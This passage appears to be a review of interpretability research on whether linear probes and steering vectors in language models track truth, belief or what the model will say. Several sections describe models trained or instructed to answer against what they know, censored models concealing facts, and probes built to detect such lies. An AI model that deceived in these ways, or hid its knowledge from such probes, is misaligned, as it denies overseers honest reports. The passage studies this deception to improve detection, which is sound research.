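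In another experiment, adding a vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the truthfulness score by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts similar to those used to compute the steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to high variance in the classifier's scores. However, their measure divides the difference by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make the result smaller for a given difference.

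The experiments do not show that the alternative directions produce the same outputs. The null-space argument is still correct as linear algebra, and these models may have many directions that have little effect on truthfulness in particular.

Venkatesh and Kurapath name three kinds of extra assumption that might make a steering vector identifiable: that the underlying factors are statistically independent, that the representation is sparse, or that the relevant features stay the same across environments. They tested none of these. In the three-entry example, sparsity would not single out one vector, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) both have a single nonzero entry. Choosing the shortest vector with the same effect would give a unique answer, (½, −½, 0), but would provide no evidence that the model's own activations move in that direction.

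### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

Many different directions can also produce the same behaviour when that behaviour has nothing to do with truth. In 2024 a researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in Python. They then searched for other vectors that had similar effects on a later layer, requiring each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors generally still made the model write code.

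This need not mean that the model has 800 representations of code. If perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine similarity c with one direction, geometry requires that

(number of vectors) × c² ≤ 1

For 800 vectors, c can be as high as 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then move the activations by about 0.7 along the shared direction. The original vector, with a length of 7, would move them as far if its cosine with that direction were 0.1. This fits the researcher's finding that the new vectors worked at lengths of about 20 but stopped working when shortened to 7.

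The average of the first 20 vectors also failed, but an average of perpendicular vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. When the researcher lengthened the averages to compensate, the model wrote code again. A shared direction would explain this too, but the layers in between are nonlinear, so they might also turn quite different inputs into similar outputs.

### Cones of truth directions

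Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for several perpendicular directions that control a model's verdicts. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They trained vectors so that adding them would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements and ablating them would make it answer "No" to true ones, while its responses to unrelated instructions would stay nearly unchanged.

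A set of k such vectors defines a cone, which contains every combination of them with non-negative weights. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 combinations from each cone and measured how often ablation made a correct answer wrong:

| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B (%) | Qwen 7B (%) | Qwen 14B (%) | Gemma 2B (%) | Gemma 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
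| Three | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Four | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| Five | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

In the larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone changed nearly every answer. Yu and colleagues tried the same method on sentiment but did not find a meaningful cone.

They conclude that truth has a richer structure than a single direction, and note that most of the cone's vectors have almost no overlap with the difference of means. In Gemma 9B, the vectors after the first have cosine similarities of around 10⁻⁹ with it. Two unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the search procedure probably forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

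A cone can also arise from a single direction. Suppose the verdict depends, to first order, on how far an added vector moves the activations along one direction g. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of up to 0.45 with g, and adding any of them, or any combination of them with non-negative weights, would push the verdict towards "Yes". That such combinations work is therefore not evidence that truth has five dimensions.

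That covers adding vectors, but ablation is different because it removes whatever the activation already has along a direction. Even so, a direction can pass both of Yu and colleagues' tests while carrying no information about truth. Imagine a model that answers "Yes" when

x₁ + x₂ − 2 > 0

where x₁ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and x₂ is always 2. The model answers every statement correctly. Ablating the second entry sets x₂ to zero, so the model answers "No" to true statements. Adding 2 to it makes the model answer "Yes" to false ones. Yet x₂ has the same value for every statement. It affects how readily the model says "Yes", and no probe could use it to classify anything.

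Requiring unrelated outputs to stay the same would not necessarily exclude such a direction, because requests for summaries or rewriting rarely call for a yes or no. However, Yu and colleagues found that the model, when free to choose any word, sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after steering. This suggests that the vectors do more than favour one English word, but they may still control agreement instead of truth. Asking "Is this statement false?" could help distinguish the two, because "Yes" is then the right answer to false statements. A vector that makes a false statement look true should change the answer from "Yes" to "No", whereas a vector for agreement should leave it at "Yes".

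### General directions and specific ones

Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-8B along a shared truth direction did not work across many kinds of question, although it should have if the model used that direction. They added one general direction and 14 dataset-specific directions, found by repeated projection, one at a time at layer 15. The test used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

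They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised the natural log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the model initially gives the correct answer ten times the probability of the wrong one, a change of 0.05 makes the ratio about 10.5, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 9.3.

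Steering had the largest effects where the model was already confident in the correct answer, at about 0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The effects were minimal where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so the specific directions did little to correct mistakes. Ying and colleagues say that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably reverse its answers. The specific directions helped mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the likelihood of the wrong one more.

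Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the result depends more on how well the training data match the test than on general directions as such. A test that included flattery might favour the general direction.

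They also suggest that general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's outputs. The first claim cannot be literally true of the directions they extracted. They projected out the general direction before finding the specific ones, so it should be perpendicular to all of them, and a nonzero vector cannot be a weighted sum of vectors perpendicular to it. Also, if a general direction were a sum of directions that each affect the output, adding it would also affect the output.

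The experiment used a single steering strength for its main comparison and found small differences of 0.05 and 0.07. If the direction itself causes the effect, steering with the opposite sign should reverse it. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how large a change to expect from any disturbance. Without these comparisons, the differences are weak evidence that models use specific truth directions rather than general ones.

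### Swapping the values of individual neurons

Steering can produce activations that never normally occur. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, mostly avoided this by swapping in naturally occurring values. They paired true and false statements that differed only in the claimed attribute, then replaced a neuron's value on one statement with its value on the other. In each of four models from different families, replacing the values of one or two neurons reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57 per cent.

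This identifies where a verdict comes from much more definitely than a steering vector does, partly because Ahmad and colleagues considered a fixed list of neurons and other directions taken from the model's weights rather than every possible direction. All the directions on their list promote or suppress words for truth and falsity in the output, but some had no effect on the verdict and others worked against it. A direction can thus look strongly related to truth without helping the model answer correctly.

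They also found that removing a component can understate its importance. Write λ = 1 for the main neurons' normal signal, 0 for no signal, and −1 for the signal from the partner statement. Between −1 and 1, another direction's contribution to the right verdict is approximately

contribution = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 52 had a reliably negative γ, so they opposed those neurons' signal. Suppose the main neurons contribute 10 and a direction with a = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2, for a total of 8. Removing the main signal changes the second contribution to 1. The total falls by 7, although the main neurons were contributing 10. The same kind of opposition could make a steering vector look weaker than its direct effect.

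### What the model might be using

If moving activations along a direction changes the model's verdicts a lot, then later layers respond to that change, which a probe alone cannot show. But if a model answers questions about truth using its representation of common belief, moving activations along that feature would change its verdicts as effectively as moving them along a truth feature would. Swapping in natural activation values has the same limitation on easy facts, because replacing "Paris is in Italy" with "Paris is in France" changes what is true, what people believe and what the model believes together.

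Asking different questions about the same statement could help distinguish between truth-like directions. For the claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, a direction specific to truth should change the answer to "Is this true?" but not to "Do most people believe this?". A direction for common belief should change the answer to the second question. If it also changed the answer to the first, that would suggest the model relies on common belief to judge truth. A direction for agreement might change both answers.

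A model that answers in the voice of a character may rely on a representation of what the character accepts as true. Altering that representation would change the model's answer without changing the model's own belief, if it has one. So even a vector that changed only the first answer could be acting on the character's view rather than the model's.

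## Models trained or told to answer against what they know

A probe that matches the right answer on easy facts may be reading what the model knows or what it is about to say. To separate the two, researchers build a case in which a model can answer a question correctly but reliably answers it wrongly, and then check which answer the probe gives. There are several ways to build one:

| Case | Statement | True | Model has learned it | Model affirms it |
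|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error trained for one character | 12 + 5 = 27 | No | No | Yes |
| Instruction to lie | Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| False fact implanted by training | Cakes normally bake at 450 °F | No | Yes | Yes |

Training a model to give wrong answers, or telling it to lie, makes what it says differ from what it has learned. Of these methods, only implanting a false fact makes what the model has learned differ from the truth. The entries in the "learned" column are always inferred, because nobody can directly check what a model knows.

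### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models separately on twelve tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names one of two characters, Alice or Bob. The training labels are correct when the prompt names Alice, but follow a simple, wrong rule when it names Bob. Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one, such as 12 + 5 = 27. He puts a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, and he calls a review positive if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive ones. These rules sometimes give the right answer, so reversing Bob's verdicts would not recover the truth.

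Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. The training data therefore cannot determine which of the two a probe learns. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts can show which, because a probe for the correct answer should still give the correct answer there, while a probe for the model's output should make Bob's mistakes.

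They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and tested on how well it ranks statements by truth in Bob's prompts. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels and tested the same way in Alice's prompts. A score of 0 means the probe being scored tracks the truth no better than Bob's answers do, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if Alice were answering.

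The hardest test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. Depending on the task, harder questions involved larger numbers, smaller cities or texts that other language models predicted poorly. This imitates a situation where people can check a model only on easy questions. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

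| Method | Alice to Bob (%) | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones (%) | All questions to Bob's hard ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 | – |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 | – |
| Difference of means | 76 | 69 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| Principal-component method | 66 | 54 | 36 |

This success is less surprising on arithmetic, because the easiest way for a model to check whether a total is wrong in Bob's way is to work out the right total first. The truth may be readable there because Bob's answer depends on it. But Bob's rule for hemispheres requires only the longitude, and his rule for reviews requires only a list of words. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap on each of these two tasks, compared with 49 to 88 per cent on the five kinds of arithmetic. So these models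 represent the correct answer even when they don't need it to produce Bob's.

### Why the layer matters

Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer, even though the correct one could still be recovered from those layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

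The formula for negated statements explains how both can happen. Suppose the correct answer moves the activation along g, and the answer the model will give moves it along h. In Alice's prompts the two answers always agree, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along g + h. Where Bob is wrong the answers disagree, so this probe follows the truth if g is longer than h and follows Bob if h is longer. A probe trained on Bob's prompts could still find g. It would make sense for h to grow in later layers, since they have to prepare the output.

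To pick a layer without labels for Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin over chance, measured on the kind of data it was trained on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. All the scores in the table use this rule. Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in these same models, so the scores may be slightly too high.

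However, the middle-layer direction may contribute little to producing the answers. Mallen and colleagues also reflected activations across the plane perpendicular to each probe's direction, which reverses the activations' position along it. Difference-of-means directions affected the output far more than logistic regression directions, as Marks and Tegmark had found, but the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where these probes transfer best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the disturbance caused by the reflection may compound over the remaining layers and hide the true effect.

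### CCS on quirky models

After training on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard ones, while logistic regression on the same contrast pairs recovered 75 per cent. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can also train on questions nobody can answer. But when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions from both characters, its score fell to 15 per cent (an AUROC of about 0.58), even though they used correct labels to choose the probe's sign.

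They don't explain the fall, but the proofs of Farquhar and colleagues suggest a reason. The answer that the character in the prompt would give is a yes-or-no feature of the question, so it passes the consistency test just as truth does. In Alice's prompts the two features coincide, so a direction that mixes them does no harm. Once Bob's prompts are in the training set, CCS can find a direction that tracks the character's answer instead of the truth.

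CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67 per cent of the gap when each task used a single template, but none of it when the prompts came in ten or more styles. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52 per cent. This fits the finding of Poulis and colleagues that such a question makes truth directions more similar across tasks.

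CCS was more consistent than the supervised probes in one respect. When it classified Alice's easy questions well, it nearly always classified Bob's hard ones well too, and it rarely switched to Bob's answers. A supervised probe could do very well on Alice's questions and still give Bob's answers on his. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS is valuable because it tends to find features that do not change with context, not because it needs no labels.

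### Is Alice just another character?

Alice is right on every question in these datasets, so the results above would be the same if the probes tracked "what Alice would say" instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues considered this possibility before they ran the experiments, and set out three hypotheses. A model might represent each character's view only when that character is present. It might represent every character's view all the time. Or it might represent one central view, which is true or at least typical, and adjust the output to suit the context.

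In the reverse test, probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not switch to Alice's answers in Alice's prompts. This suggests that Bob's view can still be read from the activations when he is absent, which counts against the first hypothesis and somewhat in favour of the second. It also makes the main result weaker evidence about truth, because if both views are always present, the correct one may persist for the same reason as the incorrect one.

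A model can represent more than one view at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Zhu and colleagues on short stories whose main character may hold a false belief. Linear probes could accurately decode both what the character believed and what was true.

A model trained on ordinary text could not keep the views of everyone mentioned in its training data readable at all times, because its activations have limited room. Mallen and colleagues make this point and suggest fine-tuning with more than the two characters they used, to see how many views fit. It would also be useful to train the model so that Alice makes mistakes on only one subject. A probe trained on her answers to other subjects should then give correct answers on that subject if it tracks the model's own knowledge, and repeat her mistakes if it tracks what Alice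 would say.

### Instructions to deceive

It is much simpler to tell a model to lie than to train it to. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One demanded honesty, one was neutral, and one told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and must assess the statement incorrectly. They write that the models readily complied, but the share of answers that were factually correct varied a great deal:

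| Model | Neutral, plain statements (%) | Deceptive, plain statements (%) | Deceptive, negated statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 49 | 57 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 61 |

A model that fully complied would have values of about zero in the last two columns. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B came near that on plain statements, and Long and colleagues used these two models for their probes.

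Long and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each prompt. Under all three prompts, the probes predicted the required answer, most accurately in the middle layers. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Logistic regression trained on these reversed labels finds −θ instead of θ, with the same accuracy. A probe that perfectly predicts the required lie would therefore perfectly predict the truth if its sign were reversed, so its accuracy cannot show which of the two the model represents.

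*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that a probe fitted where the model complies cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, and may fail elsewhere even though the truth remains linearly recoverable. The remedy, which Mallen and colleagues used, is to train a probe in one context and test it in the other. A probe trained under the honest prompt follows the truth if it still ranks true statements above false ones under the deceptive prompt, and follows the prescribed answer if the ranking reverses. Lampinen and colleagues found such a reversal on "opposite day".

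Under the deceptive prompt, Gemma-2-9B still gave the correct answer to 44 per cent of negated statements. These statements allow a further test, because a probe for the answer the model is about to give would give a different result from a probe for the answer the prompt required.

Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and lies because of a late change in which word it selects, though they acknowledge that their probes cannot prove this. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from many thousands, to compare the prompts. In Llama, the average feature values under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close.

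These averages combine true and false statements, so comparing them can miss even a complete reversal of a truth feature. Suppose a feature is active for true statements under the honest prompt and for false ones under the deceptive prompt. If half the statements are true, its average is the same under both prompts. The shift that Long and colleagues measured more likely reflects the instruction to deceive. It is useful for detecting such instructions but provides little evidence about truth features.

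### Truth relative to the preceding text

A probe can also classify a statement differently when the preceding text contains ordinary information and no instruction to lie. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the hypothesis that its shortest day is in December. They then removed the premise, negated it, swapped it for an unrelated one or replaced its letters with random characters.

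In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses alone gave them an average probability of 0.50. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78 and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24, as they should. But unrelated premises changed the probability by about 90 per cent as much as relevant ones did, and random characters had a similar effect. Training the probe on texts that included premises roughly halved these errors.

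A probe's response to a relevant premise is reasonable, since the model may represent the hypothesis as more likely. This doesn't justify the probe's response to random characters. That response also suggests that when a probe's classification changes after a prompt about Bob or a dishonest assistant, some of the change may come simply from adding different text.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model trusts what the text asserts or its own view of it. A model told that "New York is in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect could reason from that claim or disregard it. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version tended more than the base version to take assertions at face value. So a probe may measure "true if the text is right" in one model and something closer to "true" in another.

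An earlier sentence's position along these directions also affects the positions of later sentences. In Llama-2-13B, moving a premise towards "false" lowered the probe's probability for hypotheses the premise supports, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised it for hypotheses the premise contradicts. This suggests that the model uses the direction to draw inferences, but it could do so equally well with claims it treats as true only within the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that reversals mostly affect statements relevant to the conversation, while the positions of generic information usually stay the same, so checking a probe on unrelated facts would not reveal the reversals.

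### Facts implanted by training

Researchers cannot use Bob's mistakes or instructed lies to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's belief, because in both cases the model has presumably learned the right answer. They need a model that believes something they know to be false. Common misconceptions are poor candidates because a model has usually read the corrections too. An implanted falsehood is better because the experimenter chooses it and trains the model to accept it. For such a claim, a truth probe should output "false" and a belief probe "true". A probe for common belief should also output "false", provided the implant has not changed what the model represents other people as believing.

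In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their most successful method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with a persuasive system prompt and with direct edits to the model's weights.

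Slocum and colleagues tested for belief in the model's behaviour before examining its activations. A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450 °F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained and the prompted models usually reasoned this way. The researchers then challenged the claim, in one test by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and in another by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly held on to the claim, whereas the prompted ones often gave it up.

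Next, they trained logistic regression probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. A belief probe should do this, and the result is good evidence that these probes do not simply track truth.

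However, the probes gave similar results for facts asserted in a prompt, even though the model readily abandoned those facts. Either the model briefly believes what a persuasive prompt tells it, or the probes track what the model currently treats as correct. The probes may even track something simpler, such as how probable a sentence is, since training on 40,000 documents about baking at 450 °F also makes a sentence with that temperature more probable. They may also track whether a sentence agrees with the preceding text, as it does when the prompt has asserted the same fact.

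Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true ones and 20 they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, so the activations still distinguished them from ordinary knowledge. The probes missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about conceivable earlier events.

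That pattern would make sense if the model had kept some record of the truth, because it had learned nothing that contradicted the later events. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe's ability to distinguish implanted facts does not imply that the model disbelieves them. They found that one of these probes used features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such traces, but they may not do so completely if false facts prompt more expressions of surprise than true ones.

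The stricter test also illustrates how a model can have more than one truth-like direction. A direction found from general knowledge and a direction trained to detect implanted falsehoods both classify ordinary facts correctly, but the first classifies an implanted falsehood as true and the second classifies it as false. Deciding which one is the model's belief takes evidence beyond the probes themselves.

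A model with an implanted fact still says what it believes, since it affirms what it has learned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of training models to believe something false and also lie about it. Such a model would believe that cakes bake at 450 °F but say 350 °F, which is true. A truth probe would then agree with the model's output, but a belief probe would not. Alan Cooney's models with hidden beliefs were a step toward this, and activation probes did poorly on them.

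### Establishing that a model knows

All these designs assume that the model knows or believes something it does not say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether a fact was successfully implanted takes the same methods as checking any other belief, and has the same problems with role-play and sensitivity to context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), for example, a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt lists held them more firmly than a model that was only prompted, but still gave them up when challenged over several turns, so the experimenter has to decide how much resistance counts as belief.

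Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose training discourages accurate answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They worry that a model trained specifically to lie may be a poor stand-in for one that learned to lie in ordinary development, because the trained behaviour may be confined to a narrow part of the model and therefore easy to detect. They wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

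They have three kinds of evidence that the models know these facts:

- Asked the same question several times, the models usually give false or evasive answers but occasionally give correct ones.
- Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects brings out facts that the models had not stated. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model's share of facts rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model.
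- Shown one of its own answers as if another model had written it, a censored model judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did.

Together these make a strong case that the information is in the models, but it is less clear that the models believe it. Their training text presumably included both official and independent accounts of the same events, and a model might represent each as what certain sources assert. One of the most effective ways to extract the facts was to have the model continue a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" answers evasively and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better answer. The model then gives the correct answer as a character's answer, much as it does with Alice.

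Casademunt and colleagues also trained activation probes to detect false answers. The probes did about as well as asking the model to classify its own answers on the smaller model, and somewhat worse on the larger one. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent the truth of their censored statements. This is doubtful because each training pair used the same sentence ("The world's largest mammal is the blue whale"), once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The sentence is equally true both times, so the probe can only have learned the effect of the instruction. It may detect censored falsehoods because the model represents that the situation calls for false answers. The researchers also chose the wording of the instructions by how well the resulting probes did on the evaluation datasets, which include a small set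 of the censored questions, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

Their worry about models built to lie applies to the quirky models too. Most of the 96 were trained with a method that makes only a small, restricted change to the weights, which may have added Bob's mistakes without much changing how the model processes questions. When Mallen and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell only modestly, from 76 to 69 per cent, but this training was still brief compared with the process that shapes a model's ordinary habits.

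The probes could also be used to detect when the model was answering as Bob. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on new questions were by comparison. Without any examples of Bob, this method separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. It did less well on three tasks where the model behaved similarly for both characters, so it was not just detecting the name.

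A model that uses the same untruthful mechanism in every context would be harder to detect. If it answers correctly only on questions that people can check, its easy and hard answers come from the same mechanism, and there is no honest context like Alice's on which to train a probe. Mallen and colleagues did not test this case but suggest it for future experiments.

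## When a truth-tracking feature would count as the model's belief

Researchers who claim that a model lies, or that they have implanted a false belief in it, need some idea of what it means for a model to believe something. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a representation inside a model should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

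Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on a language model. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and learn which the person considers more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and change its activations in far more detail than they can a person's brain activity.

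### The four criteria

A representation is accurate if a probe reading it correctly classifies statements whose truth the model ought to know. Accuracy is a criterion because beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that is mostly wrong would not. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. They would start with true beliefs and look for false ones once the method works.

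Accuracy tests require questions with settled answers, so they exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where people would most like to know a model's view. They also can't distinguish truth from many other properties the feature might track, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community", because these give the same answers as "true" on settled questions.

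To be coherent, a probe's outputs should be roughly consistent, including across paraphrases such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also extend to logical combinations, so if it works on two separate claims, it should work on their conjunction too. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

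Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. If truth lies along the same line for cities and numbers, but with the "true" end reversed, reading it counts as using two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because without it nobody could read a model's beliefs on a new subject. Whether a representation meets the requirement also depends on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more complex. A decoder that could predict which layer to read might therefore work everywhere, even though no single layer does.

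The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it works out what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's invented examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If an experimenter moves the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. This test is more demanding than asking the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, because the changed belief has to affect a decision about something else.

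Use is also the hardest criterion to test. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make it write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of changing a belief is harder to predict. True beliefs can help a model either inform or deceive someone, so the expected change in behaviour depends on what the model is doing.

### Could two rival features meet all four?

The criteria exclude many of the features that have caused trouble for probes:

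| Feature | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|
| Whether the text mentions cats | Accuracy, coherence |
| A truth direction that works only for statements about cities | Uniformity |
| A readable direction that later layers ignore | Use |
| What most people believe | Possibly none |
| What a reliable source would write | Possibly none |

Common belief is accurate on settled questions, roughly coherent and not confined to one subject. A model that predicts human writing would also use a representation of it constantly. A feature that tracks truth would be more accurate than one that tracks common belief only on questions where most people are wrong, and the model's own belief is also most likely to be wrong on those questions.

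The four criteria allow more than one feature per model to qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein value coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way. But coherence applies to each feature separately, so a model could have two coherent features that represent two different views.

A model may use both a feature that tracks the facts and one that tracks a character's beliefs, but a finer test of use might distinguish them. Suppose that in a story, Anna's keys are in a drawer but she thinks they are in her bag. To continue the story well, a model needs to represent Anna's belief to predict that she looks in the bag, and the keys' actual location to predict that she doesn't find them there. Changing the representation of her belief should change where she looks, and changing the representation of the keys' location should change what she finds. Even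 so, the keys are in the drawer only in the story, so the feature that tracks their location need not represent anything the model believes about the real world.

### The simulated-speaker argument

Farquhar and colleagues expect any method that looks for consistency to have trouble with features of this kind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Powerful language models can simulate the beliefs of many different speakers.
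2. Representing those beliefs helps a model predict text, so it will probably have features for them.
3. Each speaker's beliefs are consistent enough to pass the tests that a method sets for knowledge.

If these claims are right, a method could find some speaker's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge, no matter how many consistency tests it adds. The argument does not show that a method will do so.

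Robert Huben, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, made a similar argument in a December 2022 reply to Burns. Burns had discussed three candidates: what a human would say, what the model believes, and what a misaligned AI system would say. Huben thought a model good at role-play might have hundreds. They could include the views of an anarcho-syndicalist and a liberal who both have superhuman knowledge, and they would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways. He accepted that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted to see experimental evidence.

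Having hundreds of candidates would not by itself make Burns's plan fail, because choosing one from 300 takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits of information, fewer than the ten he was prepared to accept. Getting those bits is the harder problem, because a question helps only if the candidates disagree about it and researchers can tell which answer is the model's own.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but a model can simulate a speaker without keeping a feature for that speaker's opinions. It might represent who is speaking and work out the opinion only when the text requires it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found a dominant direction for how strongly a model is operating as its default assistant. This is consistent with the model representing speakers without storing their opinions, because the direction concerns the speaker's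 identity rather than which statements the speaker accepts.

Sturgeon and colleagues describe a related proposal, the Persona Selection Model, in which a model constantly selects the persona that best fits its context. If it adopted only one at a time, few speakers' beliefs would be active on a given input, as Burns expects. But a probe trained on reliable text might then follow whichever persona the model had selected, so the model's own view could be missing even from a short list of candidates. Probes can also read both a story character's false belief and the truth, which is evidence that more than one view can be active at once.

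The second premise depends on how uncertain a model is about who is speaking. Suppose a text could come from three kinds of author, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second kind would reject a claim. To predict whether the author accepts the claim, the model needs only the combined probability of the other two kinds, 0.8. Representing the three opinions separately is useful only if it helps predict later text, for instance because the next sentence may reveal the author.

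Burns suggested that a model might simulate every persona likely enough to have written the text, which may be just one when the author is obvious. But researchers often give probes sentences without context, which almost anyone could have written. A probe could also be tracking the combined figure of 0.8 instead of truth, because a weighted average of coherent views obeys the laws of probability.

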